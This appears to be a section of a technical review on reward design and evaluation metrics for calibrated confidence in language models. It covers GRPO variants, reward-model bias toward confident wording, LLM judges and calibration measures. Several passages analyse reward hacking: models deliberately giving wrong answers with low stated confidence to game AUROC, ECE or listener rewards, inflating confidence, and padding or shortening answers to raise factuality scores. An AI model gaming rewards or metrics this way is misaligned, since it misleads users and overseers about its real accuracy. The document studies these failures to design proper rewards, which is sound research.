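For example, suppose a model believes that three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Half of its sampled forecasts give those figures and half give 50%, 40% and 10%. Under the multi-outcome Brier score, the rewards have standard deviations of 0.08 if the first candidate wins, 0.12 if the second does and 0.02 if the third does. The target becomes 50%, 17% and 33%. The third candidate's share more than triples because every sample gives that candidate 10%, which makes the rewards nearly equal when that candidate wins. The standard deviations and the target change as the reports change, so no single distorted forecast describes a whole training run.

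Ye and colleagues measured the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. The table shows results after 39 training steps on 3,188 forecasts, with the Brier score on its 0-to-2 scale. Unusable forecasts received the worst possible score.

| | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
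|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.01 | −1.52 | −2.13 | −1.54 |
| Unusable forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. The 121 unusable forecasts explain roughly half of the gap in Brier score in the two runs with the Brier reward, but none of it in the runs with the log reward. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair of runs on forecasts that were usable in both, and the division still made the forecasts significantly worse. Differences in accuracy were not significant.

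The division sharpened forecasts in these runs, as it does when there are only two outcomes. The proof assumes that all samples in a group are based on the same evidence. Each AlphaBet sample was based on its own searches, so the formula describes these samples only approximately.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A model can also express uncertainty through the variety of its answers. If 60% of a country's adults would answer "yes" to a survey question, a model that imitates a random adult should say "yes" 60% of the time. A reward for matching this 60/40 split has to compare several samples, because a single answer can only be "yes" or "no".

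*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward of this kind. Each response earns twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other samples that gave the same answer. The expected reward is highest when the model's answers match the target distribution, so the reward is strictly proper for the distribution as a whole.

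Now suppose GRPO draws two samples. If one is "yes" and the other "no", they earn 1.2 and 0.8, and subtracting the mean leaves +0.2 for "yes" and −0.2 for "no". If both are "yes", each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and subtracting the mean leaves zero. Subtracting the mean always cancels the repetition penalty, because both samples incur it equally. The remaining signal favors only the more popular answer, so the model learns to say "yes" every time.

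In larger groups, a response that repeats a common answer lowers the rewards of the other samples that gave it. The group's total reward counts this as a cost. Subtracting the mean turns it into a benefit, since a response's advantage rises when the others earn less. Gao and colleagues therefore compare GRPO to a tournament. For the 60/40 question, their formula gives these end points:

| Samples per question | Share of "yes" after GRPO training |
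|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
| Very many | 70% |

Larger groups help but never reach 60%.

A correction called Team-GRPO gives each response credit for what it adds to the group. In groups of three or more, the credit is the group's total reward minus a scaled version of what the other samples would have earned without that response. The scaling brings their total up to the full group size. For this reward with four samples, ordinary GRPO has the same effect if the repetition penalty is tripled. With two samples, no multiplier works, because the penalty cancels whatever its size. In that case, Team-GRPO credits each response with the sum of both rewards, minus an estimate that does not depend on that response.

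Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The table shows the squared distance between the model's answers and the real distribution on 510 unseen questions, so lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.197.

| Method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by standard deviation | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
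| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO left the model much further from public opinion than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its answers agreed with each other. Also dividing by the standard deviation did not help, giving a distance of 0.508. A version that did not subtract the group mean reached a distance of 0.131, so in this case subtracting the mean, a standard technique for reducing noise, made the result worse.

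The same algebra applies to rewards that score a set of numerical answers with the CRPS. Suppose each answer's reward is half its average distance from the other answers, minus its distance from the truth. With two answers, the bonus for spread is the same for both and cancels, so the model trains on absolute error alone and learns to give its median every time. With 12 answers, the update keeps about 45% of the intended bonus. The Distribution-Aware Reward described earlier rewards each answer for its effect on the whole set's score, which is close to Gao and colleagues' correction.

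Rewards that depend only on a response's own report and the outcome do not have this problem.

### Floors, clipping and format penalties

Programmers usually limit the log score because it has no lower bound. One way is to clip the report before computing the score, for example at 0.001 and 0.999. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected score, but an agent with a belief of 0.9995 gets the same score for any report above 0.999.

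The other way is to put a floor under the score itself. Ye and colleagues did this in their log-reward runs, using 0.001 whenever the probability given to the actual outcome was lower, and they prove that the result is improper. An agent that gives an unlikely event zero probability pays a limited penalty if it happens and gets a perfect score if it doesn't. On yes-or-no questions, the size of the distortion depends on the floor:

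| Floor on the probability | Lowest possible log score | Beliefs for which stating 0 is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | Below about 0.3% |
| 0.0067 | −5 | Below about 1.8% |
| 0.05 | −3 | Below about 13% |

The same distortion occurs at high probabilities, where the best report jumps to 1. A floor of 0.001 is harmless for most purposes, but a floor of 0.05 would train an agent to report a probability of 0 for a risk it believes is 10%.

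GRPO and PPO also clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability beyond a set limit. Clipping does not seem to bias reports. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the algorithms without the division kept an ECE of 0.008 or less even under a very tight limit. Gao and colleagues found that reusing each batch of samples for eight updates changed the final probabilities by at most 0.074, summed over all answers.

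A penalty for unreadable output doesn't change which report scores best, as long as the model can state its honest forecast in a valid format and the penalty is worse than that forecast's expected score. Suppose the reward is the log score and unreadable output gets −0.5. An agent with a belief of 0.5 expects −0.69 from an honest forecast, so it would score higher by writing nonsense. The same holds for any belief between about 0.2 and 0.8. Returning 0 for unreadable output is worse still, because negative Brier and log scores never exceed 0, so nonsense would score at least as well as any forecast.

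In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoid this by scoring unreadable output no higher than the worst valid forecast. With the log score, for example, unreadable output earns −8 and the worst valid forecast about −6.9.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Many training setups include a KL penalty, which holds the model close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty can keep the text fluent, but it also preserves the reference model's habits of stating confidence. Turtel and colleagues omit it because it makes training trade expected score against similarity to the reference model instead of maximizing expected score alone.

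The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each report by e^(r/β), where r is that report's expected reward. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, and the reference model's reports for a question are roughly normal with standard deviation s. The average report then stops short of the belief, leaving this fraction of the original gap:

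β/(β + 2s²).

For a model with a belief of 0.7 whose reference version states about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the results are:

| KL weight β | Average report after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |

A reference model that nearly always states the same number is harder to correct, because s is small. The calculation considers only the stated number, whereas a real penalty also covers the reasoning before it. Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty weight of 0.001 in the CRISPR experiment and still got an ECE of 0.04 or less without the division, so a small penalty need not ruin calibration. They did not vary the weight.

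### Five proper rewards on one model

Even when the processing doesn't change which report is best, training may stop before the model learns to give that report. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rewards, using a version of GRPO without the division or the KL penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, for 200 steps on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They tested it on 965 other questions.

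Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(c² + (1 − c)²). The other two rewards come from a family that lets the designer choose w(c), which sets how strongly the reward corrects a misreport at each confidence level. Beta(2,8) concentrates the correction on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) near 0.5.

The second column below, calculated from the formulas, is w at a report of 0.1 divided by w at a report of 0.5. Separation means the same thing as in the CRISPR experiment.

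| Reward | Correction at 0.1 relative to 0.5 | Log score | Brier score | ECE | Separation | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
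| Untrained model | | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, apparently because it corrects errors only weakly at low probabilities (second column). Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so a good forecaster often has to state low probabilities. An honest report still gets the highest expected reward there, but barely more than a slightly wrong one. Log and Beta(2,8), the two rewards with the strongest correction at low probabilities, had the lowest ECE.

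Differences among the other four rewards are less certain, because the main comparison used one training run for each. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds:

| Reward | Average Brier score | ECE in each run | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1651 | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |

The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score in the main comparison, but over three seeds the log reward did slightly better on that metric. The main comparison is therefore weak evidence that teams should train on the metric they will report. The log reward had a larger advantage in ECE, although its worst run (0.063) was worse than the best Brier run (0.059). The difference between the rewards was more consistent in a statistical breakdown of the errors, where log-trained forecasts were less noisy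 and Brier-trained forecasts carried more information about the outcome.

All five rewards also used the same learning rate and training length, which may have suited some better than others. The models wrote responses of very different lengths, so the runs did not use equal amounts of computation. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of question. It supports avoiding Beta(8,8) more strongly than it supports any choice among the other rewards.

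Training can also settle on a report that the reward does not favor. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models came to forecast 50% for every question, which Levy attributed to the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation in these runs and said it had weakened the results.

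The division is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it normally pushes reports to the extremes. But a model that always outputs 50% is hard to train away from that number. If every sample in a group contains the same number, all the rewards are equal and the update is zero, whatever the outcome.

Levy had more success rewarding forecasts for matching the current price on Polymarket, a prediction market where prices act as probabilities. The price is the same for every sample and does not depend on how the event turns out, so dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update for each question. The average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from −1.66 to −0.42. A model trained this way learns to agree with the market even when it is wrong.

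## When people or learned judges reward confident wording

The rewards discussed so far have formulas that a designer can check, but chat models also learn from rewards that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Training then adjusts the chat model to raise that score. Because the reward model scores the whole response, including any stated confidence, it implicitly defines an f(c) and a g(c). An auditor can estimate them by changing only the stated confidence and recording the new score.

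### Reward models that favor high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran this test on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a good response and a worse one. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then ended each response with a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

The table shows results for three models, excluding ties. ArmoRM is a published reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a chat model that was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its probabilities can still serve as scores. The third model is the one Leng and colleagues used to train Llama3-8B, and the last column shows it after a repair described below.

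| Share of pairs in which... | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama reward model | Llama reward model, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence beat low on the same good response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence beat low on the same bad response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| The good response won, with no confidence stated | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| The good response won with low confidence, against the bad one with high | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |

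In the first three columns, f and g both tend to rise with c, so the agent does best by stating a high number whatever it believes. This is worse than the linear score, under which an agent that doubts its answer does best by stating 0.

All 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence when the prompt included an instruction to state confidence. Without that instruction, the bias was weaker in most of them. ArmoRM favored high confidence on only 61% of good responses and 53% of bad ones, and one model, StableLM 2 12B, favored low confidence instead. An audit should therefore use the same prompts as the training job. These counts also show only the direction of the bias, not its size, so a reward model could favor high confidence on every pair by a margin too small to matter in training.

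### What the bias does in training

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one run, no prompt asked for confidence, so the reward model had no stated confidence to score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it. Comparing these two runs is the cleanest test of the bias. The table gives ECE averaged over six question sets, and its last columns show the two repairs.

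| Model and prompt | Before PPO | PPO, confidence not requested | PPO, confidence requested | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, direct answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral, step-by-step reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Requesting confidence during training made Llama's calibration worse by about 0.05 and barely changed Mistral's. PPO without those requests did not raise average ECE, so the results support the paper's claim that RLHF makes models overconfident less strongly than its text suggests. Llama's higher accuracy after training is part of the reason average ECE did not rise, because it narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if stated confidence stays high.

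The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each response in a set of preference pairs appears once with high confidence and once with low. The reward model learns to score high confidence above low on the preferred response and below it on the rejected one. The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a score s for what remains, and compares s with a running average m of recent scores. With confidence c rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

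s + 2(s − m)(c − 0.5).

Both repairs lowered ECE in all four settings. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

Neither repair makes the reward proper, though. The PPO-C reward is linear in c, so the best report is 1 if the agent expects an above-average score and 0 if it expects a below-average one. At c = 0 the reward equals m however bad the answer is, so a model that states 0 isn't penalized for answering carelessly. PPO-M's retraining data contain no confidence scores between 4 and 6, and the scores within each range are random, so the reward model can't learn from them that 7 suits one answer and 10 another. A "preferred" response is also only better than the other response in its pair, and both may be wrong.

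The results fit this reading. With step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better after PPO-M than after PPO with confidence requested. The average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.57 rather than 0.54 for Llama and 0.60 rather than 0.55 for Mistral. Much of the gain in ECE therefore came from lower confidence overall, and many answers still had confidence that was far too high. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, the Llama model trained with PPO-C got 10% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.80, so its average confidence must have been around 90%.

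Applying the PPO-M idea to DPO worked better. For Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and separation rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data accounted for more than half of the drop in ECE and nearly half of the rise in separation.

### What human raters prefer

A reward model learns from people's choices, so its bias may come from them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the bias in four datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedging phrases appeared in 4.47% of preferred responses and 5.02% of rejected ones, and phrases expressing certainty appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%, respectively. Raters thus did not favor confident phrases. They may have mildly disliked hedges, but people may also hedge more in responses that are worse for other reasons, and one of the four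 datasets is synthetic.

The reward model's scores show a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues gave the model questions about capital cities with different openings for the answer. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

Readers treat a plain statement much like a confident one. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues showed only the opening of an answer and asked whether participants would rely on it or look the answer up. About 90% relied on confident openings and about the same share on plain ones, but only about 10% relied on hedged ones. A model that learns to drop every hedge therefore overclaims, in effect, even if it never uses a confident phrase.

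People can also keep making worse choices after the misleading answers stop. In a 50-round version of the game, with feedback after each round, one group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. In the later rounds, where the wording always matched the truth, this group made the right choice 86% of the time. A group that had seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%.

### Language models as judges

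Many teams now use a language model as a judge, to grade answers against a key or to pick the better of two responses. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested grading against a key by adding hedges to answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. The judge had the reference answer, so a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" should have made no difference. The table shows how often two judges marked GPT-4's answers correct.

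| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 48% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% | 32% | 24% |

These percentages give f and g for an agent that can either hedge or not. If a verdict of "correct" earns 1, an agent with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.78 from the smaller judge for a plain answer and 0.34 for a hedged one. From the larger judge it expects 0.70 and 0.65, so the penalty for an honest hedge is smaller but still there. Because hedging lowers the pass rate of both right and wrong answers, the plain answer is the best report at every belief.

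Human judges in the same study decided by correctness and ignored the hedges. This need not conflict with the preference data, because "Is this right?" and "Which response is better?" are different questions. A team that collects ratings could ask the two questions separately.

The bias also appears where there is no answer key. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scoring job interviews gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61.

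Newer judges can reward hedged wording instead. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) edited 96 descriptions and answers that a model had written about images. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added stock openings about the visual evidence, but kept the claims the same. Average scores rose by 0.20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and by 0.17 with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

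The hedges may not explain the whole rise, because they were added along with other edits. Some of the rise may also be deserved. The judges had flagged between 56% and 64% of the original responses as containing invented details, and a good reward should score a false claim higher when it is hedged than when it is stated flatly. The reward would be at fault if it also favored hedges on true claims, but an average over all 96 responses can't separate the two cases.

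In a large set of preference pairs labeled by language models, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on those pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model hedged 2.3 times as often as before, and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. A team therefore can't assume that a learned judge favors confident wording, and has to test the judge on the team's own task, scoring right and wrong answers separately.

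### Factuality rewards that favor saying less

A model can also avoid errors by saying very little. For long answers, a common reward is the share of the response's claims that are judged true when checked separately. If a model could make four claims about a person, and gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being true, making all four has an expected reward of 0.76. Making only the first has an expected reward of 0.95, so the model does best to leave out the other three.

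Vague claims benefit in the same way. "Born in the twentieth century" is more likely to be true than an exact date and counts just as much. This is the verbal equivalent of the hit-only interval reward, which always favors the widest range.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models in its experiments commonly learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. One attempted remedy rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. The judge still chose the trained model's shorter answers, possibly because the longer originals contained so many errors.

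Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one base model with five published methods and found an extreme case. One method, FAITH, uses short reference answers and a reward suited to them. When asked for biographies, the FAITH model made 0.6 claims per response, compared with 27.6 before training, but its share of supported claims was the highest of any model, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the base model. On a second set of prompts, most of its responses contained no claims, and its share of supported claims was 10% if empty responses counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded. The reward was not the only cause of the brevity, which came partly from the supervised training that preceded it.

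The obvious correction is to pay for detail, but that can reward padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared several combinations, using a judge to decide how often the trained model's answer beat the base model's:

| Reward | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Factuality | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 45.7% |

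Adding only a reward for detail raised both the number and share of true claims, but the answers got worse because the model added general statements with little bearing on the question. When a reward for relevance replaced the one for detail, the share of true claims was 23 percentage points higher than the base model's, and their number rose by 23%.

The factuality part of this reward already favors padding. Amatya and colleagues give it as S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. In the example above, the best choice is to make the first three claims, for an expected reward of 0.61. Adding ten safe but irrelevant claims, each believed with probability 0.99, raises the expected reward to 0.88.

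Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies from their version of this method. The rate ranged from 36% to 45% among the methods that produced long answers, so this result doesn't prove that the reward caused the filler. They also trained for a tenth of the original number of steps.

The evidence on short and padded answers is therefore better than the evidence on vague ones, which few experiments measure directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to test for vagueness before training. The test rewrites a response to touch on many aspects without detail, then produces a more specific version of about the same length. If a reward scores the vague version higher, length can't be the reason.

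### Rewarding what a listener accepts

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) bases the reward partly on how the wording affects a listener. One language model, the speaker, answers trivia questions in a sentence or two. A second, the listener, receives the response with the answer blanked out and accepts or rejects it based on the phrasing alone. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects tie for the best outcome. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 questions, used this ranking to build 13,785 preference pairs and trained the speaker on them with DPO.

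Five human annotators then judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after training. The analysis left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. They accepted 32 of the original model's wrong answers but only 17 of the trained model's, while accepted right answers went from 31 to 30. This is good evidence that the new wording was informative to people as well as to the simulated listener, though five annotators is a small group.

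Whether such a reward is honest depends on the listener's stakes. The annotators' instructions put numbers on the four outcomes:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | +1 | −0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | −1 | +1 |

If the speaker earns these points too, a speaker who believes its answer is right with probability p expects 2p − 1 points if the listener accepts the answer and 1 − 1.5p if the listener rejects it. These are equal at p of about 0.57, so the speaker does best to sound sure above that point and unsure below it, which is also what the listener would want. (The annotators' instructions were to reject below 50%, which doesn't quite match the points.) The reward is therefore proper in the same limited sense as a reward for abstaining. If the speaker instead earned a point whenever the listener accepted, it would do best to sound sure every time.

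A listener with higher stakes can't tell which of the confident answers to accept, which is a problem with any single threshold. Training with listeners whose stakes vary would give the speaker a reason to express finer degrees of confidence, just as averaging over thresholds does when the speaker states a number.

The reward also fails the test for confidence reward hacking. A speaker that deliberately gives a wrong answer and sounds unsure gets +1 every time, while a speaker that honestly gives an answer it believes with probability 0.95 expects 0.9. A reward of 0 for every rejection and −1.33 for an accepted error would keep the threshold at 0.57 and remove this incentive. This change may also bring the reward closer to the user's real stakes, since a user who rejects an answer has to look up the correct one whether the rejected answer was right or wrong.

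The trained Mistral model did not exploit the flaw in this way. Its overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45% because it said "I don't know" on 25% of questions, up from 1%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 60%. The original model had got only 33% of the skipped questions right, so the abstentions were mostly sensible. DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a model little chance to find new ways to exploit the payoffs, and reinforcement learning with the same payoffs would give it more.

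Listener-based training also needs a speaker that can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because people react to a hedge whether or not it is warranted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when experimenters hedged only a system's incorrect turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them fell on incorrect turns. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the incorrect turns it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

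## Evaluation metrics that favor misreporting

A metric can shape an agent's reports even if no training run uses it as a reward. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model with a sound reward, tests them on the same questions and releases the one with the lowest calibration error. Like reinforcement learning, this process tries several ways of reporting and keeps the one that scores best. Teams choose prompts, stopping points and training methods in the same way, so an evaluation metric needs the same check as a reward.

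Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of question. A model can tell them apart, and its best answers are right 90% of the time on the first kind and 50% on the second. The table compares four ways the model could report, assuming the test is large enough that chance has a negligible effect on the results.

| Reporting style | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk–coverage area | Accuracy minus Brier |
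|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: states 0.9 and 0.5 | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Vague: always states 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Inflated: states 0.99 and 0.98 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Gives up: states 0.9 on the first kind, answers the second wrongly on purpose and states 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Lower is better for ECE, the Brier score and the risk–coverage area. The honest model is alone in first place only in the last column, which shows the average reward under RLCR, the correctness-and-Brier scheme with k = 1.

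### Why ECE favors vague reports

On a very large test, the honest and vague models tie on expected calibration error (ECE), but on a small test the vague model tends to score better. Suppose the test has 50 questions of each kind, and the model gets 47 of the first kind and 23 of the second right. The honest model's two bins are each off by 0.04, so its ECE is 0.04. These errors are in opposite directions, so they cancel when the vague model puts all the questions in one bin. That bin has exactly 70 right answers out of 100, which gives the vague model an ECE of 0.

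Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that pooling, which replaces every report with the average report, never raises the error measured by ECE or the other calibration measures then in use, whatever the outcomes.

More precise reports make the problem worse. In an example from the same paper, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the evaluator groups only identical reports. An honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice, so each group contains one outcome, and the ECE is at least 1/3. With 1,000 questions, a forecaster who always states 0.5 can expect an ECE of about 0.01. A forecaster who always states 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated but still does far better than the honest one.

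Grouping reports into wider bins reduces the penalty for precision but doesn't remove it. An honest forecaster's sampling error grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins its reports occupy (*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Lu, Wu and colleagues tested how this affects comparisons between models, using checkpoints of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. When they used the usual confidence error to check whether the more accurate checkpoints were better calibrated, the answer with 5 bins was the opposite of the answer with 2,000.

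### What AUROC and risk–coverage curves ignore

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Earlier tables called this separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the reported confidences, with ties counted as half. The inflated model in the table keeps the honest model's order, so it gets the same AUROC, even though it reports near-certainty on answers that are right no more than half the time.

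AUROC can also improve when a model gets worse at answering. The model that gives up replaces 25 uncertain right answers per hundred with obvious errors, and its AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.95. This is confidence reward hacking again, and a team that compared models only by AUROC and ECE would choose the hacked model.

A risk–coverage curve detects this trick. The evaluator sorts answers by stated confidence, keeps the most confident share and plots the error rate among those kept. Coverage here means the share of answers kept, not the share of intervals that contain the truth. Deliberate errors raise the right-hand end of the curve, increasing the area under it from 0.16 to 0.24. But the curve uses only the order of the reports, so the honest model and the inflated one have identical curves, even though a user who accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would get 10% errors from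 the honest model and 30% from the inflated one. Tan and colleagues point out that a recent training reward based on this area is not proper.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Since 2024, some theorists have asked whether any calibration measure can avoid these problems. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements. A measure should be truthful, meaning that a forecaster who knows the probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. It should also be complete, meaning that the average error of accurate forecasts shrinks towards zero as the test grows, and sound, meaning that the average error of inaccurate forecasts does not.

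The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips gets 0.25 on every flip, however many there are. Existing calibration measures are complete but not truthful, which Haghtalab and colleagues show with events that come in blocks of three. The first event is a coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens, so an honest forecaster states 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the coin will usually have landed slightly unevenly, which gives the honest forecaster an ECE of about 0.013.

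A strategic forecaster can improve its ECE by misreporting its beliefs about the events it is certain of. If the coin event happens, it states 0.5 for the second event, which it knows will not happen. If the coin event does not happen, it states 0.5 for the third, which it knows will happen. Exactly half of the events it gave 0.5 then happen, so its ECE is 0. But its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

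The same strategy also works on several smoother measures designed to improve on ECE. More generally, a strategic forecaster can get a much lower smooth calibration error (a version of ECE without hard bin edges) than an honest one on any series of independent events whose probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1.

Haghtalab and colleagues' replacement computes smooth calibration error on a random half of the forecasts and averages the result over all possible subsets. A forecaster can no longer count on one error cancelling another, because a subset may include only one of the two. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve, which limits the reward for misreporting but does not eliminate it.

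Hartline and colleagues eliminate it in a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits every report before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Their method adds up the errors in each bin, squares the total and does not divide by the size of the bin. If a bin contains reports c for events with true probabilities p, the expected square is

(sum of (c − p))² + sum of p(1 − p).

Honest reports make the first part zero. The second part has the same total however the forecaster divides the questions among bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by pooling questions. The usual squared version of ECE instead divides by bin size, so each extra bin raises the expected error.

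Their main measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the reports into two bins at a boundary between 0 and 1 and averages the error over all boundaries. The table shows expected values for the honest and vague models on 100 questions drawn at random from the two kinds.

| Measure (lower is better) | Honest | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Squared ECE, usual weights | 0.0034 | 0.0021 |
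| Averaged two-bin error | 0.0017 | 0.0021 |

Each value in the last row equals the model's Brier score divided by the number of questions, which is true for any calibrated model. The measure therefore ranks calibrated models exactly as the Brier score does. Unlike the Brier score, it shrinks towards zero for a calibrated model as the test grows, while the inflated model's error would stay at about 0.08.

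Lu and colleagues show that applying a truthful measure to stated confidence is not enough when a model chooses its own answer, because the model can change which answer it is graded on. With honest confidence q, its expected error depends on q(1 − q), so it can lower that error by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, as it can under the Brier score alone. Adding the model's error rate corrects this by giving (1 − q) + q(1 − q), or 1 − q², which falls steadily as q rises. This is one minus the expected RLCR reward, so two separate lines of research reached the same correction.

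Lu and colleagues' truthful errors kept the same trend on the image classifiers at every number of bins. They had first rescaled the classifiers' probabilities to make them nearly calibrated. They caution that the ranking guarantee may fail for post-trained language models, which are often badly calibrated.

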